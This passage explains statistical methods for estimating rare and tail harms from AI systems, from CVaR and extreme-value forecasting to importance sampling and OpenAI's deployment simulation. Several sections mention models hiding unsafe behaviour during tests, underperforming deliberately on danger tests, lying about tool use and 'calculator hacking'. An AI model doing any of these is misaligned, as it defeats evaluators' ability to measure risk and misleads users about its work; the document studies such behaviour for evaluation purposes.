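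CVaR at 95% is the average risk score on the worst 5% of prompts, or about 45 prompts. The table shows results for five of the models. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the share of each model's total risk score that comes from those worst prompts.

| Model | Mean risk score | CVaR at 95% (95% interval) | Share from worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.16 | 1.69 (1.31–2.00) | 54% |
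| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.45 | 3.78 (3.30–4.25) | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.46 | 3.50 (3.15–3.83) | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 0.75 | 4.52 (4.07–4.94) | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.15 | 8.40 (6.89–10.17) | 19% |

Only two of the 11 models ranked differently on CVaR than on the mean. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from second to third, and Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from third to second. Their intervals overlap, so the swap may be due to chance.

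Abhishek and colleagues conclude that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in tail risk, but their model-level results don't support this. Among models whose average risks are within 10% of each other, CVaR never differs by more than about 13%. They also cite a "decision flip" between gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek Chat, but these models rank seventh and eighth on both measures.

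The tail did show other patterns that the means did not. More than half of the safest model's remaining risk came from about 45 prompts, the highest concentration of any model, so its developers would know which prompts to examine. Unreliable information had the highest average score in every model, but bias contributed most to the worst 5% of answers in 8 of the 11.

These risk scores don't measure amounts of harm, because they average judges' ratings that are ordinal, like the labels "mild" and "severe". Refusals can also lower a model's score, whether or not refusing was the right response. Two of the judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were among the models tested, but removing any one judge changed the rankings very little.

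### The tail of a test and the tail of use

The researchers chose SHARP's prompts for being sensitive, so the worst 5% of them are not the worst 5% of conversations. A tail measure depends even more than an average on how often each kind of case appears. The tenfold difference between A and B would disappear if half the cases in a test were critical, because critical failures would fill the worst 1% of results for each, and CVaR at 99% would be 1,000 for both. It would also disappear if the test had no critical cases, because CVaR at 99% would then be 1 for both.

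Evaluators therefore shouldn't calculate CVaR directly from a test that deliberately includes extra critical cases. If they first weight each stratum's results by the deployment distribution, they get the correct values, 201 and 21.

Sampling cases as they occur avoids the weighting but leaves very few cases that affect the estimate. In a random test of 1,000 uses, CVaR at 99% is the average of the ten worst. System A would have two critical failures on average, and each would add about 100 to the estimate. The chance of seeing no critical failures is 14% for A and 82% for B, and A's estimated CVaR would then be at most 1. A confidence interval based only on the observed cases doesn't solve this, because it can't account for a kind of failure that never occurred in the test. Estimating the probability of such failures requires other methods.

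### When the average never settles

So far a critical failure has always done the same amount of harm. Real losses can vary enormously, and in some fields they roughly follow a power law, in which the chance of a loss greater than x is

P(L > x) = (θ/x)^a

where θ is the smallest loss and a is the tail exponent. A smaller exponent means a heavier tail. The mean is aθ/(a − 1) if a is above 1, and infinite otherwise.

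Even when the mean loss is finite, a sample can badly underestimate it. *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events* (2013) discusses an exponent of 1.15, which corresponds to the rule that 20% of cases account for 80% of the total. With this exponent, most samples underestimate the mean and make a system look safer than it is. The mean is 7.7 times the smallest loss, and more than 90% of losses are below it. The largest 0.1% of losses contribute 41% of the mean. A sample of 1,000 losses has a 37% chance of containing none of these, and its average will then typically be about 40% too low.

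When losses have a power-law tail with an exponent of 1 or less, the sample average grows without limit as data accumulate. CVaR is infinite too, although VaR remains finite. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) collects estimates from many fields, including exponents of 0.6 to 0.7 for losses from cyber incidents and from nuclear accidents. Real losses can't be infinite, because there is only so much money in the world, but capping them makes the mean depend on the cap. With an exponent of 0.65, raising the cap from a million to a billion times the smallest loss multiplies the mean by 11.

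*Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) recommends estimating the tail exponent and calculating the mean from it, which partly accounts for losses too rare to appear in the sample. This usually works better than averaging the sample, but when the exponent is near 1, a small error in estimating it changes the mean a lot. An exponent of 1.2 gives a mean of 6 times the smallest loss, and 1.1 gives 11 times.

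There isn't enough data to say whether losses from AI have tails this heavy. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, incident data are still scarce and public databases rarely include exact costs. It suggests using red teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail badly, to set an upper limit on severity. But red teaming can only set a lower limit on how bad the worst failure could be, because the testers may have missed something worse.

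### Stress scenarios

If nobody can defend a loss distribution, a precise CVaR gives false confidence. Srivastava would allow tail measures only where a defensible distribution exists, and would otherwise rely on bounds and stress scenarios. A stress scenario describes a severe but plausible event and lists its assumptions. The evaluator then works out the loss and asks whether the system and the organisation could withstand it, without having to say how likely the event is.

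Suppose a company lets an agent issue refunds of up to $500 each, and a faulty update makes it approve every request. If it handles 200 requests an hour and staff need three hours to notice and stop it, the company could lose $300,000. Detecting and stopping the fault within an hour would cut that to $100,000, as long as the alarm doesn't depend on the component that failed. Knight Capital could have done a similar calculation before its faulty software cost it almost $10 million a minute.

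R-BED requires at least one such scenario for every severe or irreversible consequence, and for any system with authority to act at scale. The scenarios must cover shared components that fail everywhere at once and losses concentrated in one place. CVaR per use leaves these out because it measures losses from the worst individual uses, not the total loss on the worst day. Good evidence about expected loss can't replace a scenario, and if no one has assessed a scenario, it remains unknown whether the organisation could survive it. Srivastava hasn't tested whether these rules lead to better decisions.

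Other high-risk industries also look beyond expected outcomes. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) points out that nuclear regulators require several layers of protection and an explicit analysis of uncertainty. It adds that AI evaluators have the further problem that a model may hide unsafe behaviour during a test.

Stress scenarios depend on someone thinking of the right event, and a company that wants approval has a reason to choose a mild one. They also can't rank two systems that would both survive, or justify the cost of preventing an event that may be extremely unlikely. An evaluator with good data on ordinary failures and almost none on catastrophic ones can use CVaR for the losses the data cover and stress scenarios for the rest.

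## Estimating failures too rare to appear in ordinary testing

A test with no failures can't rule out failures as rare as system B's critical ones, but it is evidence against a high failure rate, which would probably have produced at least one failure.

### What a clean test shows

If a system fails in a share p of cases, the chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

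p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a system passes all n tests, evaluators can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below roughly 3/n, because a system with a higher rate would fail at least one of the n tests more than 95% of the time. At that confidence level, 299 clean tests show that the failure rate is below 1%, and 2,995 show that it is below 0.1%.

A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n. A developer can't bring it back down by fixing the fault and running the same tests again, because the system has then been adjusted to pass them. Lowering the bound requires new cases.

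If evaluators draw those 2,995 tests at random from real use and 1% of uses are critical, only about 30 of the tests will be critical cases. Thirty critical tests without a failure show only that the critical failure rate is below 9.5%. Both the overall bound and this one are correct, but a system could satisfy them while failing in one of every 11 critical cases.

Suppose again that a critical failure does 1,000 times as much harm as a routine one. If every failure that the 0.1% bound permits were critical, expected harm would be 1.0 per use. That is about 90 times the maximum of 0.011 that you would get by multiplying the bound by the average severity of 10.99.

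Getting the bound for critical cases below 1% by random sampling would take about 29,900 tests, of which 299 would be critical. Evaluators could learn as much about critical cases by testing 299 of them directly, as long as the cases are distinct, unlike those in the ChatGPT Health test, which were variants of a few.

Even a tight bound on the failure rate may not be enough for a widely used system. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of more than 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At that volume, a failure that occurred once in a million messages would happen more than 2,500 times a day, and ruling out that rate would take about three million tests without a failure.

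### Spending a test budget

Choosing critical cases on purpose raises the question of how many to choose. Suppose stratum h makes up a share W of real use, has severity s and failure rate p, and gets n_h tests. The estimate of expected harm is the sum of W × s × (measured failure rate) over the strata, and its variance is

Σ W²s²p(1 − p) / n_h

For a fixed total number of tests, this is smallest when each n_h is proportional to

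W × s × √(p(1 − p))

The last factor is the standard deviation of a single pass-or-fail result. A stratum should therefore get more tests if it is common, its failures are severe, or its results are hard to predict.

For system A, this product is 0.99 × 1 × 0.0995, or about 0.1, for routine cases and 0.01 × 1,000 × 0.4, or 4, for critical ones, so about 98% of the tests should go to the 1% of cases that are critical.

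| | 1,000 random uses | 1,000 tests allocated by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Routine cases | about 990 | 24 |
| Critical cases | about 10 | 976 |
| Share of tests A fails, on average | 1.19% | 19.5% |
| Standard error of expected harm (true value 2.01) | 1.41 | 0.13 |

The standard error is the typical size of the sampling error. With random tests, it is more than two-thirds of the quantity being measured. Matching the precision of the last column would take about 119,000 random tests.

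The raw failure rate of 19.5% depends on the test's mix of cases, which differs from the mix in deployment, so evaluators have to reweight the results by each stratum's share of use. They need good estimates of those shares. If critical cases actually make up 2% of use, the estimate of expected harm is too low by half, and running more tests won't correct it.

The formula needs the failure rates that the tests are supposed to measure, so evaluators usually start with a small pilot. If the pilot finds no failures in critical cases, using p = 0 would wrongly assign those cases no further tests. The upper bound on the failure rate from the pilot is a safer input. The result isn't very sensitive to the exact value. For system B, which fails in only 2% of critical cases, the formula still assigns 89% of the tests to critical cases.

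Critical tests may also cost more, since experts often have to write them. Dividing each stratum's product by the square root of the cost per test accounts for this. If a critical test cost 100 times as much as a routine one, critical cases would still get 80% of A's tests. But 24 routine tests reveal almost nothing about routine failures, so a developer who wants to reduce them needs a separate budget for routine tests.

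### Forecasting from each query's failure probability

Focusing testing on critical cases doesn't help much if failures are very rare even among those cases. At a failure rate of one in 100,000, most tests of 1,000 critical cases would find no failures. Evaluators can learn more from the same cases by measuring how close the system came to failing in each one.

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same request can get many safe answers and an occasional harmful one. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five open-weight models and collected 10,000 answers to each. When Llama 3.1 8B always picked the most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. Over 10,000 random attempts, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Qwen2.5 7B also started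 at 1.6% but reached only 64%, so the usual single-answer test would have missed this difference.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used such probabilities to forecast behaviour over far more queries than they had tested. The inputs are a test set drawn from the same distribution as the later queries, each test query's probability p of producing the behaviour, and the number n of later queries. The forecast has four steps:

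1. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
2. Keep the ten highest scores.
3. Fit a straight line to them, log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ. The slope a is negative because fewer queries reach higher scores.
4. Find the score that only one query in n should exceed, ψ_n = −(log n + b)/a, and convert it back to a probability, p_n = exp(−exp(−ψ_n)).

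The result is a forecast for the riskiest of n queries. The method relies on extreme value theory, which shows that under fairly general conditions the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, which makes the line in step 3 straight.

Suppose one test query in 100 has a failure probability of at least one in a million (10⁻⁶), and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the straight line implies that it shrinks by another third with every tenfold increase in queries. The riskiest of 100,000 queries would have a failure probability of about 1.7%, although a test of 1,000 queries with one answer each would almost certainly have shown no failures.

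The same forecast can give the chance of at least one failure across all n queries, 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ). This can be high even if each query is very unlikely to fail. With 100,000 queries that each have a one-in-100,000 chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. To save computation, most of the experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence. When they used 900 queries to make forecasts for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for the riskiest query were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and forecasts for 10,000 to 90,000 queries, 72% were that close.

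The average error over all those settings was large, at 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten, and it underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line through the top ten scores. For safety, the difference in how often the methods underestimated the risk may matter more than the difference in their average error.

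The probability of one sentence is only a stand-in for harm, because a model can express the same information in many ways. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. The forecasts had an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the riskiest query would fail more than half the time. But the experiment covered only more common failures, which are easier to forecast, because a few hundred samples can't measure very small probabilities.

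The forecast depends on ten queries, so a different test set of the same size can give quite a different line. It also assumes that the tail follows the pattern of those ten queries. If a dangerous kind of case makes up one query in 10,000, a test set of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing none, in which case the line describes only failures on more ordinary queries.

The forecast also becomes unreliable when the kinds of queries change. Jones and colleagues studied growth in the number of queries but not changes in kind, and they note that adversaries may adapt and people may use models in new settings. If people give a system harder work as they come to trust it, a forecast from early use will probably be too low. Jones and colleagues suggest repeating the forecast on recent queries as a form of monitoring.

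### Importance sampling

The forecast requires a failure probability for every test query, and estimating one by repeated sampling takes a lot of compute. Angell and colleagues reduce the compute with importance sampling. Evaluators draw answers from a model altered to fail more often, then correct the estimate for the alteration.

The inputs are a query, the original model, an altered version of it, and a judge that labels each answer harmful or not. The evaluators need to be able to calculate how likely each model is to produce any given answer. They then do the following:

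1. Draw k answers, x₁ to x_k, from the altered model.
2. Set h(xᵢ) to 1 if the judge labels answer i harmful, and to 0 otherwise.
3. Weight each answer by p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ), its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.
4. Average the weighted labels: (1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

The weights remove the effect of the alteration, so on average the estimate equals the original model's failure probability. Suppose the original gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the altered version once in five. If every harmful answer is 2,000 times likelier under the altered version, each has a weight of 1/2,000. In 500 answers from the altered version, about 100 would be harmful, and the estimate would be 100 × (1/2,000) / 500, or one in 10,000. With 500 answers from the original model, there would be a 95% chance of finding no harmful ones.

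In practice, the weights vary, and an answer with a very large weight can dominate the average. The altered model therefore has to fail often but still resemble the original. Angell and colleagues compared several altered versions on a tenth of the requests and used the best one for the rest. They could also mix the altered model with the original, which ensures that every answer the original might give remains possible.

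With 10 to 20 times fewer samples, the method produced estimates that matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples. It also worked for false statements and excessive agreement with the user, each tested on 20 ordinary queries.

The check was weakest for the rarest failures, where the method would be most useful. Ten failures in 10,000 samples are compatible with a true rate from 0.05% to 0.18%. Angell and colleagues also left out requests that produced no failures in the ordinary samples. One of their estimates was five in a trillion, too low for anyone to confirm by sampling.

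The estimate for a single query may be a poor guide to the risk in real use. When a language model reworded that same request without trying to get around the safety training, the estimated chance of a harmful answer rose about 300 million-fold, to 0.15%. Evaluators therefore have to estimate the risk over many wordings. Angell and colleagues estimated it for 7,725 rewordings and used 30% of them to predict the highest risks among the rest. The predictions were close, but entirely new requests would be a harder test, because the random split put rewordings of nearly every original request in both groups.

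In its current form, the method needs access to the model's weights, so outside evaluators can't apply it to most commercial models. The judge may miss harmful answers. Angell and colleagues tested only single answers from models that do not reason at length before answering. Applying the method to an agent's long task would require simulating how people respond at each step.

### When the altered model fails differently

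If an altered model rarely produces some kind of harmful answer that the original does produce, the estimate will usually be too low, and evaluators won't be able to detect the error from the sample.

Liu and colleagues showed that importance sampling estimates can become inaccurate if the definition of failure changes after sampling. They tested a small story-writing model and counted a story as a failure if a classifier scored its toxicity at 5 or more. The estimate was within about 3% of the reference value. When they lowered the threshold to 3 and reused the same stories, the estimate was 58% too low, because the altered model they sampled from had concentrated on the most toxic stories and produced too few of the milder ones. An evaluator who measures severe failures and later decides to include moderate ones would need to sample again for the same reason.

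Their own method, weighted ensemble sampling, never alters the model. It starts many answers, pauses them at intervals, and groups the unfinished answers by signs of how they will turn out. It copies answers in the rare, worrying groups and drops some from the common ones. The copies share their group's original weight, so a group that represented 1% of the probability still represents 1% afterwards. The estimate is the total weight of the finished answers that fail, and it is correct on average however well the grouping works. After the change of threshold, the three versions that grouped answers partly by the model's internal state were within about 2% of the reference.

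Liu and colleagues also compared the methods on Llama 3.1 8B with 1,024 samples per query. Importance sampling had errors of 31%, 44% and 129% on three kinds of harmful request, while weighted ensemble sampling had errors of 14% to 26%. This is weaker evidence against importance sampling than it appears, because the alteration had not made failures more common on the first kind of request. The original model failed 2.6% of the time, and 2.3% of the answers drawn for importance sampling were failures. These failures were also common enough that ordinary sampling would have found about 27 in 1,024 attempts and would probably have done about as well as either method.

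On a much rarer failure, which occurred in about one in 80,000 stories, the best versions of weighted ensemble sampling were about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling. Their average estimate over 40 runs was within a few percent of the reference value, but the error in an individual run was typically larger than the quantity being estimated. A single run could therefore be badly misleading, so evaluators should report the spread across several runs.

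### Estimating risk without finding a failure

Importance sampling still has to produce failing answers. In 2024, the Alignment Research Center set out to use a network's internal structure to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, without finding any input that caused one. A model that deliberately behaved well under testing might misbehave so rarely that no search would catch it, but its internal workings might still show that it could misbehave.

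Suppose a catastrophe requires 20 internal features to be active at once, and each is active 1% of the time. If they are independent, the chance is 10⁻⁴⁰, which an evaluator can calculate after observing each feature separately. But it is hard to know whether they are independent. The Center's first approach passed an approximate description of the network's activity from layer to layer, and each step lost information about how the network had computed its values. In one example, a network computes a complicated yes-or-no value twice and checks whether the results match. The results always match, but the method treats them as separate coin flips and estimates a 50% chance of a match.

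The Center acknowledged at the time that the approach had not beaten importance sampling. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) confirmed this on small language models, where the rare event was the model choosing a particular next word or word fragment on a random input. Importance sampling, which searches for inputs that cause the event and corrects for the search, was more accurate than extrapolating from the model's internal activity. Both methods were better than ordinary sampling.

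*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) later complicated that ranking. It used the same benchmark to study events with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, with reference values from about four billion random inputs. For the rarest events, the input searches often found nothing and estimated zero, while the earlier method based on internal activity tended to overestimate. The paper's new method also uses internal activity, but breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps. For example, five steps with a 10% chance each give a probability of one in 100,000. Its estimates were closer to the truth on average but more scattered.

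Parulekar and Liu's method was usually best when they penalised underestimates and overestimates about equally, but the older method was best when they penalised underestimates much more heavily, because its errors were mostly overestimates. An estimate of zero is the worst error an evaluator could make about a failure that could kill someone.

In 2025, the Alignment Research Center adopted the more concrete goal of outperforming random sampling, as described in *Competing with sampling*. In May 2026, its *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reported a first success, a method that calculates a simple network's average output from its weights without running it. On networks with four hidden layers, the method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation. Its advantage was larger for rare events. With about as much computation as N samples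 would need, it sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30%.

Those networks were untrained, with random weights. According to the accompanying paper, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), the method has good guarantees only for networks before training. Training creates structure that the approximation doesn't capture, and any dangerous behaviour would be part of that structure, so evaluators can't yet use this approach on a deployed model. In *Returning to ARC*, the Center's executive director gives the Center about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

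### Tests that weaken as danger grows

All these estimates assume that a test detects a failure when one occurs. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) places capabilities, such as helping someone make a weapon, on a single scale of danger and models what happens if tests become less sensitive at higher levels.

Suppose a system's true level of danger is y, and r(u) is how sensitive the tests are at level u. Evaluators report the highest level that any test detects. The chance that this is no higher than some level z is

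exp(−∫ r(u) du), with u running from z to y

The tests in this model never raise false alarms, so the reported level can't exceed the true one. The reported level is too low whenever the tests for the highest levels miss something, and the gap grows as those tests become less sensitive.

In one scenario, the danger scale runs to 10 and regulators want to know when a system passes 5. If sensitivity is 0.5 at every level, a system at level 10 has an 8% chance of appearing to be below 5, and its average reported level is 8. If sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6, the chance of appearing to be below 5 rises to 41% and the average reported level falls to 5.4. Quadrupling sensitivity below level 6 then reduces that chance to 9%, but raises the average reported level to only 6.4. More testing of moderate dangers makes an alarm more likely, but does much less to show how dangerous the system is.

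Bova and colleagues chose these sensitivities for illustration, and nobody has measured how the sensitivity of real tests varies with the level of danger. They give reasons to expect sensitivity to decline as danger increases. Tests for severe dangers are harder to build, competition leaves less time to build them, and a capable system may have an incentive to do badly on them. They recommend dividing effort between tests just above the current level of danger and tests for much greater dangers, since either kind alone leaves a gap.

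Missed failures also weaken the limit that a clean test result puts on the failure rate. If the true failure rate is p and a test detects only a share d of failures, a clean result limits p × d, so evaluators have to divide that limit by d to get a limit on p. With a grader that misses about half of all failures, as GPT-5 did with harmful labels in Hu and colleagues' study, 299 clean critical tests would show only that the failure rate is below about 2%, not 1%.

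If sensitivity also falls as severity rises, evaluators will underestimate the covariance between failure and severity. Suppose they catch 90% of system A's routine failures but only 30% of its critical ones. Even with perfect sampling and weighting, they would measure an expected harm of 0.61 per use, less than a third of the true 2.01. Running more tests would make this estimate more precise but would not correct the bias.

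Evaluators can check for this by planting known failures at each level of severity, much as Srivastava proposes planting errors to test human reviewers. However, planted failures may be easier to spot than real ones, and a grader's score on them does not show whether a model is behaving better because it recognises the test.

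## Modelling the conditions a system will meet in use

Even a test that catches every failure describes only the cases it contains. To estimate expected harm from its results, evaluators also need to know which cases people will bring to the system. Expected harm depends on how often a case is both difficult and severe, which evaluators can't work out from how common each kind of case is separately.

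Suppose a system fails in 20% of difficult cases and 1% of easy ones, and a failure causes 100 units of harm in severe cases and 1 in mild ones. One case in ten is difficult, and one in ten is severe. The average failure rate is 2.9% and the average severity is 10.9, regardless of how much the two groups overlap. But expected harm is about sixteen times higher if all the difficult cases are severe than if none of them are.

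| Overlap between difficult and severe cases | Expected harm per use |
|---|---|
| No difficult case is severe | 0.13 |
| Difficulty and severity are unrelated | 0.32 |
| Every difficult case is severe | 2.01 |

Separate surveys of how hard people's requests are and how much is at stake in them can't show whether the hard requests are also the high-stakes ones. Evaluators need a sample of real use in which each case is labelled for both difficulty and stakes.

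### From the test mix to the mix in use

With such a sample, evaluators can correct a test whose mix of cases differs from real use. They give each test case a weight r, which is its stratum's share of real use divided by its stratum's share of the test. Expected harm is then

(1/n) × Σ rᵢsᵢfᵢ

where n is the number of tests, sᵢ is the severity of case i, and fᵢ is 1 if the system fails it and 0 if it doesn't. Leaving out sᵢ gives the failure rate in real use. If half of a test's cases were critical, system A from the first section would fail 10.5% of them. Routine cases would get a weight of 1.98 and critical ones a weight of 0.02, which brings the failure rate back to the correct 1.19%.

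Reweighting changes how much each stratum counts, but not the cases in it. If the critical cases in the test are easier than those in real use, the reweighted result is still wrong.

The reweighted estimate also becomes unstable when the test has few cases of a kind that is common in use. Suppose a test of 1,000 cases includes only 10 critical ones, but critical cases make up 20% of use. Each critical case then has a weight of 20, and each routine case a weight of about 0.8. Changing the result of one critical case moves the estimated failure rate by two percentage points, about 25 times as much as changing the result of a routine case. With this mix, System A's expected harm would be 40 per use, with a standard error of about 25.

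A common warning sign is the effective sample size, which *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), a method for comparing language models, reports alongside its results:

ESS = (Σ rᵢ)² / Σ rᵢ²

With equal weights, the effective sample size equals the actual number of cases. In the example, it is about 215 out of 1,000. Low values seem to be uncommon but do occur. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) reweighted test questions in 120 comparisons between language models, and the effective sample size was typically about 90% of the real one but fell to 14% in the worst case. In *Beyond IPS* (2026), which estimates how changes to an advertising system would perform, the best method's average error rose from 0.19% when the effective sample was about as large as the real one to 3.45% when it was a tenth as large. Cutting a simple random sample to a tenth would only about triple the error, so the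 effective sample size can understate the problem.

The formula can also mislead evaluators who want to measure harm, because it ignores severity. In a random sample of 1,000 uses, every weight is 1, so the effective sample size is 1,000. The allocation recommended for system A in the previous section, with 976 critical tests and 24 routine ones, has an effective sample size of about 24, but its estimate of expected harm has less than a tenth of the random sample's error. If evaluators multiply each weight by severity before applying the formula, the figures become 12 for the random sample and 843 for the recommended allocation, which ranks them correctly.

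No version of the formula can reveal that a kind of case is missing from the test, because only cases in the sample have weights. According to *Inverse Probability Weighting in a Post-Bayesian World* (2026), analysts can see from the weights when a few data points dominate a result.

### Weighting failure rates by prevalence

Yu and colleagues used the simplest form of this correction in the first section's comparison of hateful and self-harm requests. They took the share of each kind of request from WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024. Sexual content made up 5.93% of that traffic, while violence or extremism made up 0.79%. A model that refused 90% of the requests in each category would get the same benchmark score for both, but it would have many more failures on sexual content.

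| | Sexual content | Violence or extremism |
|---|---|---|
| Share of traffic | 5.93% | 0.79% |
| Failures per 100,000 queries at 90% refusal | 593 | 79 |
| Severity assumed for each failure | 1 | 10 |
| Harm per 100,000 queries | 593 | 790 |

Sexual content produces 7.5 times as many failures as violence or extremism, but failures on violence or extremism do more harm in total if each is more than 7.5 times as bad. With the models' actual refusal rates, that threshold ranges from 5.4 to 13.6 across the 20 models in the comparison. If each failure on violence or extremism is ten times as bad, that category does more harm for 18 of them. A developer who used prevalence alone to decide what to fix first could easily choose the less harmful category.

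Yu and colleagues write that their calibration preserves the ranking of models, but this is true only within a category, where it multiplies every model's failure rate by the same number. Claude 3 Opus refused 84% of all requests in the benchmark and Llama 3 8B refused 71%. But adding up the calibrated rates for sexual content, violence, hate and self-harm gives Opus about 2.0 failures per 100 queries and Llama 1.4, because Opus refused fewer requests for sexual content than Llama did.

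These estimates are rough because WildChat's users may not resemble other people, and the benchmark's prompts may not resemble what those users asked. Yu and colleagues point out that a label such as "violent wrongdoing" can cover both planning an attack and writing fiction. A model could refuse most of the benchmark's requests for fiction and still help plan attacks, or the reverse.

Estimates of expected harm can also go wrong by using the typical severity instead of the average, which can be far higher. Yu and colleagues estimate what copyright violations might cost a platform with 3.65 million queries a year. They multiply the number of queries by the share that are attempts to get round the model's safety training (about 1%), the model's failure rate (0.6%), the share of complaints that reach court (0.2%) and a court award of $31,591. This gives about $14,000 a year, which they round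 to $10,000. But $31,591 is the middle of the awards on a logarithmic scale, and a few awards are in the millions. If the awards follow a bell curve on that scale, their mean is about 13 times higher, which raises the expected cost to around $180,000 a year.

In another illustration, they estimated the harm to US teenagers who talk to chatbots about suicide attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave inadequate answers in 12.5% of cases, but the estimated total harm was 14 times larger for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because they assumed that ChatGPT reaches about 20 times as many of these teenagers as Claude does. Such a total can help a health agency decide where to look first, but it doesn't mean that either model is safer for a particular teenager.

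### Replaying real conversations

A developer with its own traffic can test a new model on what people really ask, without using a benchmark's prompts as a substitute. In 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, described how OpenAI does this. Deployment Simulation has five steps:

1. The developers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
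2. The candidate model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. An AI grader checks each reply for every tracked kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies it flags is the forecast for real use.
5. After release, the developers run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

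The simulated conversations occur in their natural proportions, so the results need no reweighting. The conversations also look real to the model. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of them as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and nearly all conversations from ordinary evaluations.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4, including disallowed content (such as help with violence) and deception (such as inventing web search results). They fixed the final forecasts after GPT-5.4's release but before looking at the outcomes. They also applied the method retrospectively to earlier releases.

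The table gives six of the 20 results. The rates are per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Under GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

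The simulation was good at predicting the direction of large changes. Over three releases, 13 rates of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and the simulation got the direction right for 12 of them. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a test built from conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved, got 7 right. Three of its six misses were on extremism, where it found no failures in any model and so couldn't predict a change. For the 14 smaller changes, the two methods did about equally well, with 8 and 9 correct.

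The size of each rate was harder to predict. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the forecasts. But for GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than assuming every rate would stay the same as under GPT-5.2. It was closer on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. It was closer on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but that comparison favours the simulation because it includes only behaviours for which assuming no change was badly wrong. A developer can't know before release which behaviours those will be.

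### Where the errors came from

The largest error for GPT-5.4 was on calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but behaves as if it had searched for something. The observed rate was 21 times the forecast. This behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1's release, and the same audit would have revealed it beforehand. The method can therefore reveal a new problem and still produce a very inaccurate forecast of how common it will be later.

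An error like this could arise because people had started asking different things, or because the simulation didn't reproduce the conditions the model meets in use. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The model and the requests were the same, so any difference from the real rates had to come from the simulation or from chance. Most of the largest errors came from the simulation. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

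This is encouraging, because developers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict what people will ask. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that by July 2026, replaying GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5 gave a median error of a factor of 1.2. OpenAI now also compares a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one, so that errors common to both cancel out. But it couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5, because it had changed the simulation since making them. After each improvement of this kind, developers need a new record of forecasts to show that the method can be trusted.

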